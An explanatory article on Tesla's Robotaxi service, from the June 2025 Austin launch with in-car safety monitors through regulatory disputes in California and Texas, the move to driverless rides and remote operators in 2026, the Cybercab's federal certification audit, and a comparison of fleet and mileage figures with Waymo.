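# Tesla's Robotaxi Service: The 2025 Austin Launch and the Expansion That Followed

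## What did Tesla launch in Austin in June 2025?

Tesla Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that Tesla opened in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025. A rider calls a car with a phone app and pays for the trip, as with Uber, but software drives the car. At launch, the cars were Model Y SUVs running a modified version of the software that Tesla sells to car owners, and a Tesla employee rode along on every trip.

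SAE International, the engineering body whose scale regulators use, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within set conditions, and nobody in the car has to watch the road. An onlooker cannot tell the two apart from how the car moves. A car that crosses a whole city without anyone touching the wheel is still Level 2 if its maker relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

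Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the package Tesla sells to owners, is driver assistance despite its name. Tesla's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025), a report to shareholders, states in a footnote that FSD needs active driver supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. Tesla promised the robotaxis would use an "unsupervised" version that needed no human driver to monitor it, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025). Aregay reported for Torque News that critics doubted the launch service qualified as unsupervised. They argued that having an employee in the car ruled out any claim to Level 4, at which the system needs no human to fall back on.

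Tesla also differs from its rivals in how its cars sense the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon's Zoox equip their cars with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by laser (Fortune, 2025). Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and has relied on cameras alone since. It argues that cameras are cheap and that millions of customer cars supply driving data to train the software, so a fleet could grow quickly. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxi plan attracts federal safety scrutiny* (2025) cited experts who questioned whether a few cameras without redundant sensors could handle unexpected situations. Redundancy matters because sensors fail in different ways. For example, a radar can still measure the distance to the car ahead when low sun blinds a camera.

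Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had hinted at this service in a 2016 business plan. In April 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis on the road by 2020, most of them customers' own cars earning money when their owners weren't using them, but none existed by then. In May 2025 he predicted a million self-driving Teslas by the end of 2026, and told CNBC that the Austin service would start with 10 or 12 cars.

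### The service on launch day

Tesla did not publish the size of its fleet. Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025) put it at 10 to 20 cars, and Juurikas (2025), in the trade newsletter EVWire, reported that at least 11 had been confirmed by June 28. The cars stayed within a mapped service area of roughly 20 square miles in the south of the city, which excluded the airport, and they avoided intersections that Tesla considered difficult. Early riders said the service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight every day, with a warning that bad weather could suspend it.

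Every trip cost a flat $4.20, a marijuana joke typical of Musk. Only invited riders could book, and most were investors and online personalities friendly to the company. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla invites Robotaxi Early Access riders for 22nd June launch* reproduced the invitation email, which allowed each rider one adult guest. The service opened about two hours late. Riders complained of long waits and pickup points they could not change, and one walked about a quarter of a mile to find his car.

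The only figures from the first day come from a photograph of a Tesla control room posted by the program's head, Ashok Elluswamy. A screen in the photograph showed 112 rides and 499 miles (Fortune, 2025), an average of about 4.5 miles a ride. A month later, Tesla told investors that the fleet had driven some 7,000 miles in total, which Fortune (2025) considered meager. The whole fleet therefore averaged around 230 miles a day.

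### The monitor's seat and controls

The employee, whom Tesla called a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat, and the driver's seat stayed empty. A person in the passenger seat can stop the car but cannot properly drive it. The touchscreen had buttons to pull over, stop in the lane and contact support. In the first livestreams, monitors kept a finger over the button that opens the passenger door in an ordinary Model Y, and many viewers suspected it was a disguised emergency brake. Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) noted that monitors gripped a handle on that side, possibly with emergency controls, but that nobody had confirmed this. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*, a monitor had to get out and walk around to the driver's door to take the wheel, sometimes while the car was stopped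 in the road.

Electrek (2025), a news site on electric vehicles, argued that Tesla put the supervisor in the front passenger seat for appearances and that this made the service less safe, since a supervisor behind the wheel can correct errors in more ways than one with only a stop switch. The point about the controls is sound, because stopping is a reasonable response to an obstacle ahead but a poor one when the car is already in an oncoming lane.

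Later accounts disagree about where the monitor sat. Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes a Huge Move to Appease Regulators* and Electrek's *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat* described a general move to the driver's seat in September 2025 and linked it to regulation and the service's expansion onto highways. Yet in January 2026 Andrew Hawkins of The Verge still placed the Austin monitor in the passenger seat. Both accounts are consistent with a statement from Tesla, quoted by ArenaEV (2025), that from September 1, 2025, the employee sat in the driver's seat only on trips that involved highway driving, which the company called a "self-imposed cautious first step." The monitor stayed in the passenger seat on other Austin trips.

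Remote staff also supported the cars, but much less is public about them. Support workers could speak to riders and get a stalled car moving again, as one early video shows. On launch day, it was unclear whether Tesla also had teleoperators, who can steer, brake and accelerate a car remotely, and how often they did so.

### The first videos

Many of the invited riders filmed their trips, and most of what they posted was uneventful driving. The exceptions drew the attention.

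Rob Maurer, an investor and former podcaster, recorded the best-known incident on the first day. His car entered an intersection in a left-turn-only lane with its signal on. The steering wheel wobbled, and the car went straight into a lane meant for oncoming traffic instead of turning. It then crossed a double yellow line to get back. Reuters put the time in the wrong lane at about 6 seconds, while CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) put it at 10. No traffic was coming the other way, though a driver behind honked. According to Carscoops, the car had begun its turn one intersection too early, abandoned it midway, and made the correct left a few hundred feet later. The monitor apparently did nothing, based on an account by the Tesla news site Teslarati. Maurer said it was not a safety issue because the road was empty, but nothing in the video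 suggests that the car chose the lane because it was clear.

Two clips show sudden braking. The writer Edward Niedermeyer, following in another vehicle, filmed a robotaxi stopping abruptly twice as it passed police cars parked off the road with their lights flashing. Because he filmed from outside the car, his clip can't show whether the software or the monitor stopped it. In the other clip, shot from inside, a car braked hard with no visible obstruction, throwing a passenger forward and the passenger's belongings to the floor. Reuters did not mention any action by the monitor in that case.

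The speeding was mild. TopAuto's *Tesla self-driving taxi breaks traffic laws on its 1st day*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, described a car carrying the investor Sawyer Merritt at 35 mph just past a 30 mph speed limit sign. Another, carrying the YouTuber Herbert Ong, went 39 mph in a 35 mph zone. Ong approved, saying the car was keeping up with traffic. There is no report of a monitor objecting in either case.

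The drop-offs look worse. When Farzad Mesbahi, a former Tesla manager, and a companion pressed a button to end their ride early, the car stopped in an intersection with a traffic light, and they got out and hurried to the sidewalk. Another rider, who posts as Bearded Tesla Guy, asked his car to pull over. The screen showed a message that it would find a safe location, but the car stopped in the middle of the road. A remote support worker got it moving, and it took a second conversation to route it to the right destination. Kara Kockelman, a professor of transportation engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, told Reuters that letting people out in such places was "pretty dangerous."

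On an early ride, the investor Dave Lee was nearing his drop-off point when his car began to pull into a space that a UPS truck was already reversing into. The monitor tapped "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen and the car halted short of the truck, Futurism reported. Teslarati called it the first true intervention. Within days, another monitor took over driving a car that had just dropped off a rider known as Dirty Tesla, for reasons Futurism could not establish. On July 14, a third rider, Joe Tegtmeyer, posted that his monitor had needed to intervene at a railroad crossing.

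Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that he had not expected so many videos of problem driving on the first day. Alain Kornhauser, a professor of operations research at Princeton, said "so far so good" and that the cars had handled the situations "likely better than even good drivers." He added that driving slower than the surrounding traffic would be more dangerous.

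Koopman was reacting to the number of errors in so little driving, while Kornhauser was reacting to how the situations ended, and none of the filmed incidents ended in a collision. Kornhauser's point about traffic speed is a reasonable defense of Ong's car driving at 39 mph, but not of a car in the oncoming lane or one that lets its passengers out at a traffic light. Sam Abuelsamid, an auto technology analyst at Telemetry, went further than Koopman. He said in an Associated Press (2025) report, *Musk's 'robotaxis' draw regulatory scrutiny after video shows one driving*, that the tests as then run should stop because the software worked well much of the time and then made random, dangerous errors.

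Clips like these can prove that an event took place. Reuters confirmed the locations of at least 11 of them, and the riders' loyalty to Tesla makes it unlikely that they staged or exaggerated the faults. But the clips cannot show how often faults occurred. Nobody outside Tesla knew how many trips went unfilmed, fans may have kept some bad moments to themselves, and a video of a car in the wrong lane spreads much more widely online than footage of an hour of correct driving. The absence of a crash is also weak evidence of safety. A driver who crashed once every 1,000 miles on average would still have about a 60% chance of completing the first day's 499 miles without a crash. And because the employee monitoring the ride could stop the car, any clean record reflected both the software and the employee.

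### NHTSA's questions before and after

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had begun asking about the service six weeks before it opened. NHTSA sets standards, investigates possible defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance. Since October 2024 it had been investigating crashes in which Tesla owners used FSD in sun glare, fog or dust, and it asked its robotaxi questions as part of that investigation.

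NHTSA asked Tesla nine questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), dated May 8, with answers due by June 19. It asked which SAE level Tesla would claim for the system, how many cars would run and where, and how the robotaxi software differed from FSD. Several questions covered things outsiders could not see in June: what staff in the car and at remote desks were supposed to do, how much control a remote worker had over a car, how often people had to intervene, and what evidence would persuade Tesla that a car was ready to run without supervision. Failing to answer could cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

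On June 20, two days before the first paid ride, Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters in *US highway safety officials reviewing Tesla answers on robotaxi deployment plans* that NHTSA was reviewing Tesla's answers. Tesla reportedly asked the agency to keep them confidential (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*).

On June 23, the day after the launch, NHTSA said that it was aware of the incidents in the videos and was in contact with Tesla to gather more information. This fell short of an investigation, though some outlets, including CBS News, called it one. Shepardson pointed out in *US safety agency contacts Tesla on robotaxi issues seen in online videos* that NHTSA routinely asks manufacturers about reports of questionable driving. Many such exchanges never become formal cases.

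NHTSA followed up on July 1 with an email asking for a ride in Austin, the fleet's size, the plans for a public launch and details of remote operation. The agency would not say whether its staff ever took the ride, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Tesla answered at the end of July. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that the company requested confidentiality for the entire reply, so no public version exists.

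In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation behind the May letter to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had either failed to detect poor camera visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Those findings concern customers' cars, and the document does not mention the robotaxis, although they also depend on cameras. NHTSA also opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, including how they respond to signals and lane markings. In December 2025 it sent Tesla questions about these violations in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The subject resembles what Maurer filmed, but no link between the inquiry and the Austin videos has been established.

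## Why does the Bay Area service still have a driver in every car?

Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area have drivers because Tesla has no California permit to carry passengers without a driver. The company opened the service on July 30, 2025, about five weeks after the Austin launch, and sells it under the same Robotaxi name. In November 2026 it was still legally a chauffeured car service whose drivers use driver-assistance software.

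### How the Bay Area service works

A safety driver sits behind the wheel and is the legal driver for the whole trip. The cars run the standard FSD (Supervised) rather than Austin's modified version. Riders book through Tesla's app, since California requires customers to arrange charter rides in advance. Tesla (2025) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport, that its drivers complete classroom and road training and then undergo periodic audits. When riders sign up, the app notifies them that the car will use Level 2 software. They can ask the driver to drive manually instead.

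By October 31, 2025, Tesla had completed more than 40,000 rides in California, and FSD was on "at some point" in almost all of them. That wording doesn't specify how much of each trip the software drove.

The service area is about 1,096 square miles, more than 50 times the original Austin zone. Its size is weak evidence of the software's ability, because a driver can take over wherever the software performs poorly, and Level 2 systems need no permit on any US road.

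A power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how a driver can help. Waymo's cars are designed to send remote staff a confirmation request before crossing an intersection in a blackout. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. Tesla (2026) pointed out to the CPUC that its cars finished every ride that day, but those cars had drivers, who could treat a dark traffic light as any other motorist would.

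In the same filing, Tesla called its Austin operation an "autonomous rideshare service" and the Bay Area cars Level 2. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reported that Tesla had put both services at Level 2 in that filing, but the filing's text does not support this. The filing mentions remote operators in the Bay Area, but they back up the Austin cars.

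### California's permits, step by step

A company needs approval from two California agencies to sell driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. State rules define an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. This definition excludes driver assistance, so neither agency's autonomous-vehicle program covers a charter driver using FSD.

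The DMV's process has three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means commercial use. On April 28, 2026, the DMV approved new rules for these stages (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A maker of passenger cars must now complete 50,000 test miles in each testing stage. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

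A company with a DMV permit next needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the kind that limousine and charter bus companies hold. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that this permit does not by itself allow autonomous rides, even with someone behind the wheel. For those, the company must join one of the CPUC's autonomous-vehicle programs. Pilot permits allow passengers but no fares, while deployment permits allow both. Every participant must file quarterly reports, and driverless services must also submit a passenger safety plan. To get a driverless deployment permit, a company files a formal request, CPUC staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote, according to *Track 1A Decision*, a proposed CPUC decision (Baker, 2026).

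The table combines the California DMV lists of October 23 and November 5, 2026, with the CPUC's undated *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*.

| Permission | Tesla | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV: testing with a safety driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DMV: driverless testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| DMV: deployment | No | Yes | Yes |
| CPUC: charter-party permit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CPUC: autonomous pilot | No | Yes | Yes |
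| CPUC: autonomous deployment (fares) | No | Yes | No |

The CPUC rows may be out of date, especially for Zoox. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, wrote on November 24 that Zoox could offer paid driverless rides in California, but the CPUC list does not show this.

Tesla has held its DMV testing permit since 2014, but that permit does not allow it to collect fares, according to a DMV statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. Its charter-party permit allows fares, but only in cars that are not autonomous. Tesla can therefore charge Bay Area riders only as long as the software counts as driver assistance.

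Around the launch, the CPUC said that Tesla had no approval for autonomous passenger service, "nor has the company applied" (San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*). In February 2026, a DMV spokesperson said that Tesla had not applied for anything beyond its testing permit (*Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits*, Aaj TV's 2026 reprint of a Reuters investigation). The DMV lists from late 2026 include only permits already issued, so they don't show whether Tesla has applied since then.

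### What Texas required

Texas required much less when the Austin service opened. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) shows the law as it stood in June 2025, because it prints the wording it deleted in brackets. A car could drive itself on public roads with nobody inside if it could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, met federal standards, and had registration and insurance. Companies did not have to apply for anything, owners could choose whether to identify a car to the state as automated, and cities could not add their own rules. Tesla therefore chose to put safety monitors in its Austin cars when state law did not require them.

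The 2025 statute added an authorization for companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver. It took effect on September 1, 2025, but state agencies first had to write the detailed rules, and the requirement became enforceable only on May 28, 2026. Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out what an applicant must declare about its vehicles:

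- They can comply with traffic law.
- They have a recording device.
- Their automated driving system complies with federal law.
- They can bring themselves to a safe stop if that system fails.
- They have Texas titles and registration.
- They carry the required insurance.

The company must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews that explains how to reach a remote specialist, tow the car, and recognize whether it is driving itself. The authorization is free and does not expire. The department must approve any complete application, and the state does not require a minimum test mileage or a safety case. EVMagz reported that Tesla Robotaxi, LLC appeared in the state's system as an authorized operator on May 28, the first day of enforcement.

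The Texas definition covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5, so Tesla has declared its Texas robotaxis to be at least Level 4 while telling California that its Bay Area cars are Level 2. Both statements can be true because the software and the human's role differ between the two services, but the basis for the Texas statement is Tesla's own assertion.

Texas does most of its checking after cars are on the road. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict an authorization if an unsafe vehicle has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, but the company first gets time to fix the problem. Running a commercial driverless service without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. The department announced a public complaint process on June 2 (Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026).

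### Florida, Arizona and Nevada

In its October 2025 filing, Tesla urged California to study the laws that 15 other states, including Florida, Arizona and Nevada, have for networks of autonomous cars that riders book through an app. Tesla began driverless service in Florida in July 2026.

A favorable law has not been enough for Tesla to open a service in Phoenix, Arizona. The company had applied by July 2025 to operate in the area, both with and without supervision, according to EVXL's *Tesla Faces Regulatory Delays for Robotaxi Launch in California* (2025). By November 2026 it had announced the service but not opened it.

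Nevada requires a state permit. Tesla applied to run up to 5,000 cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas (Nevada Transportation Authority, *Notice of Application*, 2026). On August 19, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that the regulator had approved 10 cars, with a 45 mph speed cap and no airport pickups. The next day, the authority's commissioners unanimously approved a fleet of up to 5,000 for the first 12 months. The approval comes with operating conditions, and airport service needs separate consent from the county (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). It is unclear whether the limits Popa reported still apply. As of November 2026, Tesla had not started service in Las Vegas.

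### Why Bay Area and Austin crash figures do not add up to one total

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving either automated driving or driver assistance, but the thresholds differ. In a second filing, Tesla (2025) summarized the reportable crashes for Level 2 driver assistance as those involving a death, an injury treated in hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. Companies running an automated driving system (ADS) must also report less serious collisions. A scrape that costs a few thousand dollars to repair would therefore have to be reported in Austin but usually not in San Jose.

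Tesla had reported three Bay Area crashes to NHTSA by the end of October 2025. In one, a customer opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind as it slowed. Tesla concluded that its software had not caused any of them. The low count of three reports in 40,000 rides leaves out minor crashes and any that the driver prevented. Tesla also gave no mileage for those rides. Adding the three to Austin's total would mix crashes that were reported under different thresholds and happened with the human in a different role.

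State data cannot fill the gap because the reporting requirements for California's autonomous-vehicle programs do not apply to Tesla, as Pat Tsen, a CPUC deputy executive director, confirmed in March 2026. Tsen compared Tesla's service to an Uber ride in which the driver uses FSD. Companies in the programs must report trip locations, miles driven and any stoppage in which a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention. Electrek (2026) called Tesla's exclusion from these requirements a regulatory blind spot.

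Waymo has asked the CPUC to extend the quarterly reports to Level 2 services and to stop such services from calling themselves "robotaxi" or "self-driving." Tesla opposes both. It argues that the reports would confuse two distinct technologies and produce data of little value, and that the law already punishes misleading advertising. The objection to reporting is reasonable for an ordinary Uber driver who owns a Tesla, but weaker for a fleet that one company owns, staffs and markets as a robotaxi service, where trip data would help outsiders judge the software. Baker's proposed decision of September 2026 dealt with exemptions, airports and other administrative matters, and did not settle the Level 2 dispute.

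### Slow regulators or missing applications?

Musk has often blamed California's rules for the delay. He told investors in October 2024 that the state had "quite a long regulatory approval process," and that he would be "shocked" if Tesla did not get approval the next year. In July 2025 he wrote that the Bay Area expansion was "waiting on regulatory approvals," but California had no application from Tesla on file at the time. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who has advised the DMV, told Reuters the reverse was true: "regulators are ready, and they [Tesla] are not."

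California's approval process is slow. Filing dates in the CPUC's log show that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, waited almost seven months for its first driverless deployment approval, and Waymo waited about eight. Waymo was already an established operator when it asked to expand its territory on January 28, 2026, but the CPUC (2026) didn't approve the request until August 14. The DMV had cleared the same areas the year before, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Waymo took from 2014 to 2023 to get from its first tests to paid driverless rides, and in that time it obtained seven approvals and drove more than 13 million test miles.

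But Tesla has not applied, so a slow review can't be what is delaying it. The company recorded no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and has recorded only 562 since 2016. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counted more than 9 million test miles by other permit holders in the year to November 30, 2025.

The early stages can go quickly. Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, began road tests with safety drivers in December 2025, Future Transport News reported, and had a DMV driverless testing permit by May 2026 (Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*). Nuro had experience with earlier vehicles, so a newcomer might take longer.

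The minimum-mileage rule is a weak excuse for not applying, although Tesla could argue that the requirements themselves discourage applications. In comments to the DMV in 2025, it questioned the need for testing on California roads and for minimum mileage, and called the reporting rules "overly burdensome." The mileage rule was only a proposal in 2025, and 20 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the 50,000 miles in 25 days. Tesla's Bay Area fleet has very probably driven much farther than that, but those miles do not count as autonomous testing because the cars were using driver assistance. For future miles to count, Tesla would have to run the cars as autonomous test vehicles, report when drivers took over, and stop charging for those rides.

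The permit record supports the critics' claim that Tesla did not seek permission, at least through February 2026. It cannot prove Smith's further claim that the technology was not ready. That was a fair inference in 2025, when every Austin robotaxi still carried an employee, but it became harder to defend after Tesla began carrying passengers in driverless cars in Texas in January 2026.

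## How did Tesla take employees out of the cars, and how far has the service spread?

Tesla began removing its safety monitors in January 2026, starting with a few cars in Austin, and by late August the city's whole fleet appeared to be driverless. By the end of November the driverless service had reached eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida.

### Removing the monitors

In December 2025 Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside. On January 22, 2026, the company began carrying the public in Austin without a monitor, three weeks after the end-of-2025 deadline Musk had repeatedly set. Elluswamy wrote that Tesla would start with "a few" of these cars and increase their share of the fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026).

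Other Teslas followed at least some of these cars. Joe Tegtmeyer, the rider who had reported the intervention at a railroad crossing, posted a video of two robotaxis, each followed closely by a black Tesla. Electrek (2026) argued that Tesla had moved the monitor to a chase car instead of eliminating the job, and Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, agreed. This is likely, but the reports do not establish what the people in the trailing cars could do. They could not reach the robotaxi's touchscreen, so they would have needed a remote link to stop it. It is also unclear how long Tesla kept using chase cars.

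Hurd credited the change to a recent update to FSD. When earlier versions hit a serious error, they handed control to the driver and shut down while waiting. The newer software keeps trying to recover on its own, which a car with nobody at the wheel has to do. A team led by Alex Roy had just driven from Los Angeles to New York using a customer's version of the software without a human taking over, and Roy saw the recovery feature work twice during the trip. The trip is only indirect evidence about the robotaxis, because a person was there to step in.

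For months, Austin riders could get a car with or without a Tesla monitor. In May 2026, some of Tesla's roughly 50 cars in the city still had a monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026). Tesla said the number of driverless cars had risen but gave no figure. By early June, it had announced driverless service across the Austin metropolitan area (RTTNews, *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*), though this did not necessarily mean that every monitor was gone. On August 20, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet now seemed to be operating autonomously.

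### What remote staff can see and do

Tesla still has people monitoring the cars remotely who can drive them if necessary. This became public through Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies on February 3, 2026, asking about their remote staff.

Tesla replied on March 26. It wrote that nobody drives its cars remotely under normal conditions, but that in rare cases an operator may take direct control as the "final escalation maneuver" after everything else has failed, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. If the automated driving system then grants access, the operator can drive at up to 10 mph, TechSpot reported.

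The operator sees the road through a live feed from the car's cameras. ArenaEV pointed out that the picture arrives late and shows only part of the surroundings. With a half-second delay, a car would travel about 7 feet at 10 mph, or 26 feet at 35 mph, before the operator saw a hazard, which helps to explain the low speed limit. Tesla told California regulators in early 2026 that its operators work in Austin and the Bay Area, hold US driver's licenses, and undergo background checks, drug and alcohol tests, and training.

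Remote driving therefore replaces only part of what the monitor did. A remote operator can free a car stuck at a confusing intersection, but cannot take over a car traveling at 30 mph to steer it out of an oncoming lane.

Tesla was the only company in Senator Markey's investigation that allowed remote staff to drive its robotaxis, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026). Waymo's staff give guidance while the software keeps driving. Markey's office called Tesla's practice "especially concerning" given the company's history of overstating what its cars can do. In *the Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report*, his office also argued that the industry's use of remote workers raises questions about the "true level of autonomy" it has achieved. The office wants stricter safeguards for remote work when a car has no human backup on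 board.

A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, but that requirement doesn't rule out a person moving the car afterwards. Tesla's speed limits fit this reading, since the car has almost stopped before anyone can take over. The argument that the cars are Level 4 is weaker if a car has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railroad crossing, and needs a human to get it out. How often that happens matters a great deal, and the only description given, "rare", comes from Tesla itself.

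### City launches and missed targets

Tesla added seven metropolitan areas to its driverless service between April and November 2026. The areas in the table are as of November.

| Metropolitan area | Driverless service began | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | January 22, 2026 | 690 |
| Dallas | April 18, 2026 | 150 |
| Houston | April 18, 2026 | 254 |
| Miami | July 3, 2026 | 59 |
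| Orlando | July 21, 2026 | 26 |
| Tampa Bay | July 21, 2026 | 24 |
| Fort Worth | November 2, 2026 | 144 |
| San Antonio | November 9, 2026 | 274 |

The service has spread much more slowly than Musk predicted. In July 2025 he told investors that autonomous Tesla rides would "probably" be available to about half the US population by the end of the year. In October he said the Austin area alone would have at least 500 cars by year's end. On June 9, 2026, the entire robotaxi fleet was 59 cars in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Tesla had not disclosed its fleet size before the new Texas rules made it public.

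In January 2026, Tesla set another target, to open in seven more cities by the end of June. It had opened in two, Dallas and Houston, by that deadline. It opened in the seventh, San Antonio, in November, more than four months late.

Musk told investors in April 2026 that Tesla was taking a "cautious approach" to avoid injuries and deaths. The gradual removal of monitors is consistent with that, but caution doesn't explain his earlier prediction that the service would cover half the country, which he made when it was a few weeks old and every car still carried an employee.

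### The Cybercab and the federal audit

The Cybercab is a two-seat car that Tesla designed purely for driverless use. It has no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or rear window, and its doors open and close by themselves. Tesla chose two seats because, by its account, more than 90% of vehicle miles involve no more than two people. Larger groups can book a Model Y. The company wants to bring operating costs below 30 cents a mile.

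Tesla began producing the Cybercab in April 2026. On September 3, it sent dozens of them onto Austin's streets, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The federal safety regulator dates the start of commercial service to that day, although CBT News wrote that Tesla had not said when it would begin charging for rides. Tesla added Dallas on November 19 and scheduled Miami for December 10.

The Cybercab has no manual controls, so nobody can take the wheel if it gets stuck, as monitors could in the Model Y. The Austin Fire Department warned that a stalled Cybercab blocking a street could be harder to clear, and its firefighters have learned to move the car using the touchscreen.

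The car also raised the question of whether it met the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the US legal requirements for equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can check the certification afterwards. Tesla certified that the Cybercab complies with every *applicable* standard, which leaves open how many standards it decided did not apply.

NHTSA opened an audit, numbered AQ26002, on the day of the launch. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit examines the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, though only 45 Cybercabs were registered in Texas at the time. On September 10 the agency ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath. Because the audit is about certification, a favorable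 result would not show that the software drives well.

Zoox also builds a robotaxi without manual controls. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said Zoox had shown its design to be as safe as a vehicle that meets all the standards, Gizmodo reported. Tesla maintains that the Cybercab already meets them. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The proposal supports the idea that such a car can be safe without a brake pedal. It also suggests that the existing rule requires one, although agencies sometimes amend rules just to make them clearer.

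### Registered cars, working cars and miles

The largest figure for Tesla's fleet comes from the Texas register, which lists cars that may operate without a driver, whether or not they are carrying passengers. It listed about 420 Tesla vehicles on September 3, 2026, and 1,958 on December 4, of which 1,224 were Cybercabs and 734 were Model Ys. Tesla added 200 Cybercabs to the register on November 17 alone.

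There is no official count of cars in daily use. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that combines public data with sightings, put the fleet at more than 1,300 in early December. That is about two-thirds of the number registered in Texas, even though Tesla also operates in Florida and California. Volunteers may have missed some cars, but many of the registered cars had probably not entered service.

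Mileage is a better measure of activity, as long as the miles compared are of the same kind. Tesla had passed 2.4 million paid miles by July 22, 2026, but it did not reach 1 million driverless miles until around the beginning of September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. At least 1.4 million of the paid miles must therefore have been driven with an employee in the car.

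Driverless mileage then rose quickly, to more than 3.3 million by October 21. In the week ending October 18, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, 30% more than the week before. Waymo averaged 406,000 a week there. Musk replied to a chart of the two figures online that "it was never a real contest."

Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the chart compared different periods. Tesla publishes its mileage weekly, while Waymo publishes about three months after each quarter ends, so Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for the spring. Nationally, Waymo's spring average was about seven times Tesla's best week, and its cars drove more in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla's did in all its driverless markets combined.

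| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles registered in Texas | 1,302 (November 10, 2026) | 1,297 (November 10, 2026) |
| Driverless miles per week, Austin | 438,000 (week ending October 18, 2026) | 406,000 (average, April–June 2026) |
| Driverless miles per week, US | 558,000 (best week as of late October 2026) | 3.9 million (average, April–June 2026) |
| Total driverless miles | More than 3.3 million (October 21, 2026) | 271.3 million (end of June 2026) |
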